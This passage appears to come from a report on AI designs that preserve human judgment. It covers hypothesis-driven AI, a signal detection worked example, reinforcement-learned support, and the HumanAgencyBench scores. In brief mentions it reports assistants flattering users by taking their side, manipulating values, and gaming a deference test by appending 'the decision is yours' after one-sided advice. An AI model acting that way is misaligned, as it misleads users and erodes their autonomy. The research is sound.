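Another idea is to have the AI argue both sides. The farm trial suggests this because a coin flip determined which side its analysts heard. The nearest test is *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), a web experiment with 290 people. It compared AI that recommends an answer with hypothesis-driven AI, which offers evidence for and against the possible answers and leaves the person to choose.

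People performed equally well with both designs, but those who received recommendations needed less evidence to reach a judgment, which changed the kinds of mistakes they made. Experts were as susceptible to this as novices.

Signal detection theory, which Benk and Miller used, explains how this can happen. It separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they require before saying "yes". If H is the share of real problems a person flags, F is the share of harmless cases they flag, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

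sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½·(z(H) + z(F))

A study that reports only accuracy can miss differences in the errors people make. For example, suppose two people each review 100 fraudulent invoices and 100 genuine ones. The first flags 71 of the fraudulent invoices and 13 of the genuine ones. The second has a lower threshold for flagging and flags 87 and 29. Both judge 158 of the 200 invoices correctly and have a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.7, but the first misses 29 frauds and the second misses 13.

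The person with the lower threshold is better if missed frauds do more harm than false accusations, and worse if they do less. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the choice of design shifted the threshold, and users might not notice that their standards had changed. That is a reason, for the sake of human autonomy, to prefer the design that gives evidence on both sides, even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

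A third approach changes the form of help from one decision to the next. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations* describes two experiments by Buçinca and Gajos, who used reinforcement learning, a method of training software by trial and error, to choose what support to give. When they trained the software to maximise accuracy, people made significantly more accurate decisions than with an AI that always gave the answer and an explanation. In many cases, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Training the software requires a record of which decisions turned out right, so this method would be much harder to use for judgement calls.

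Other measures remain proposals. According to Okoone, the Solve researchers suggest giving reasons for both accepting and rejecting an application, disclosing uncertainty once it crosses a fixed threshold, and inviting people to disagree. Their 2025 paper also proposes that evaluators use the AI as a sounding board, questioning it before they decide. This is a kind of reflection prompt, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. It assumes that the AI will raise useful doubts when questioned. If the AI responds as the consultants' model did, people could become more convinced of a wrong answer.

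Such measures may also reduce user satisfaction. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the AI that took the user's side, so an agent that argues against its user's plan may get lower ratings even when its advice is better. A developer that judges designs by those ratings could drop the ones that best protect users' judgment.

### Scoring assistants on support for human agency

Developers could instead test directly whether an assistant leaves people in charge. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores assistants on six behaviours:

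- asking clarifying questions
- avoiding manipulation of the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- deferring important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- maintaining social boundaries

Language models do most of the testing. They write simulated user requests, check that the requests suit the behaviour being tested, and evaluate the assistant's responses. This makes it easy to test many assistants and add new cases.

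The assistants showed low to moderate support for human agency, with large differences between developers and between behaviours. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but the worst on avoiding value manipulation. An overall score can therefore hide a weakness in the behaviour that matters most to a user. For example, a person who asks for advice about a family conflict has more reason to worry about manipulation than about whether the assistant encourages learning.

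Neither more capable models nor models with more training in following instructions consistently scored higher, so developers can't rely on general progress to produce these behaviours. The published scores are for assistants from 2025, which newer models have since replaced.

The benchmark measures what an assistant writes but not how it affects the reader. An assistant could end every answer with "the decision is yours" and score well on deferring decisions, even if it had argued for only one option. A model that does the scoring may also fail to detect the same problems as the model it scores. Researchers could test the benchmark by randomly assigning people to high-scoring and low-scoring assistants and measuring how often they choose the side their assistant favours, as the farm trial did.
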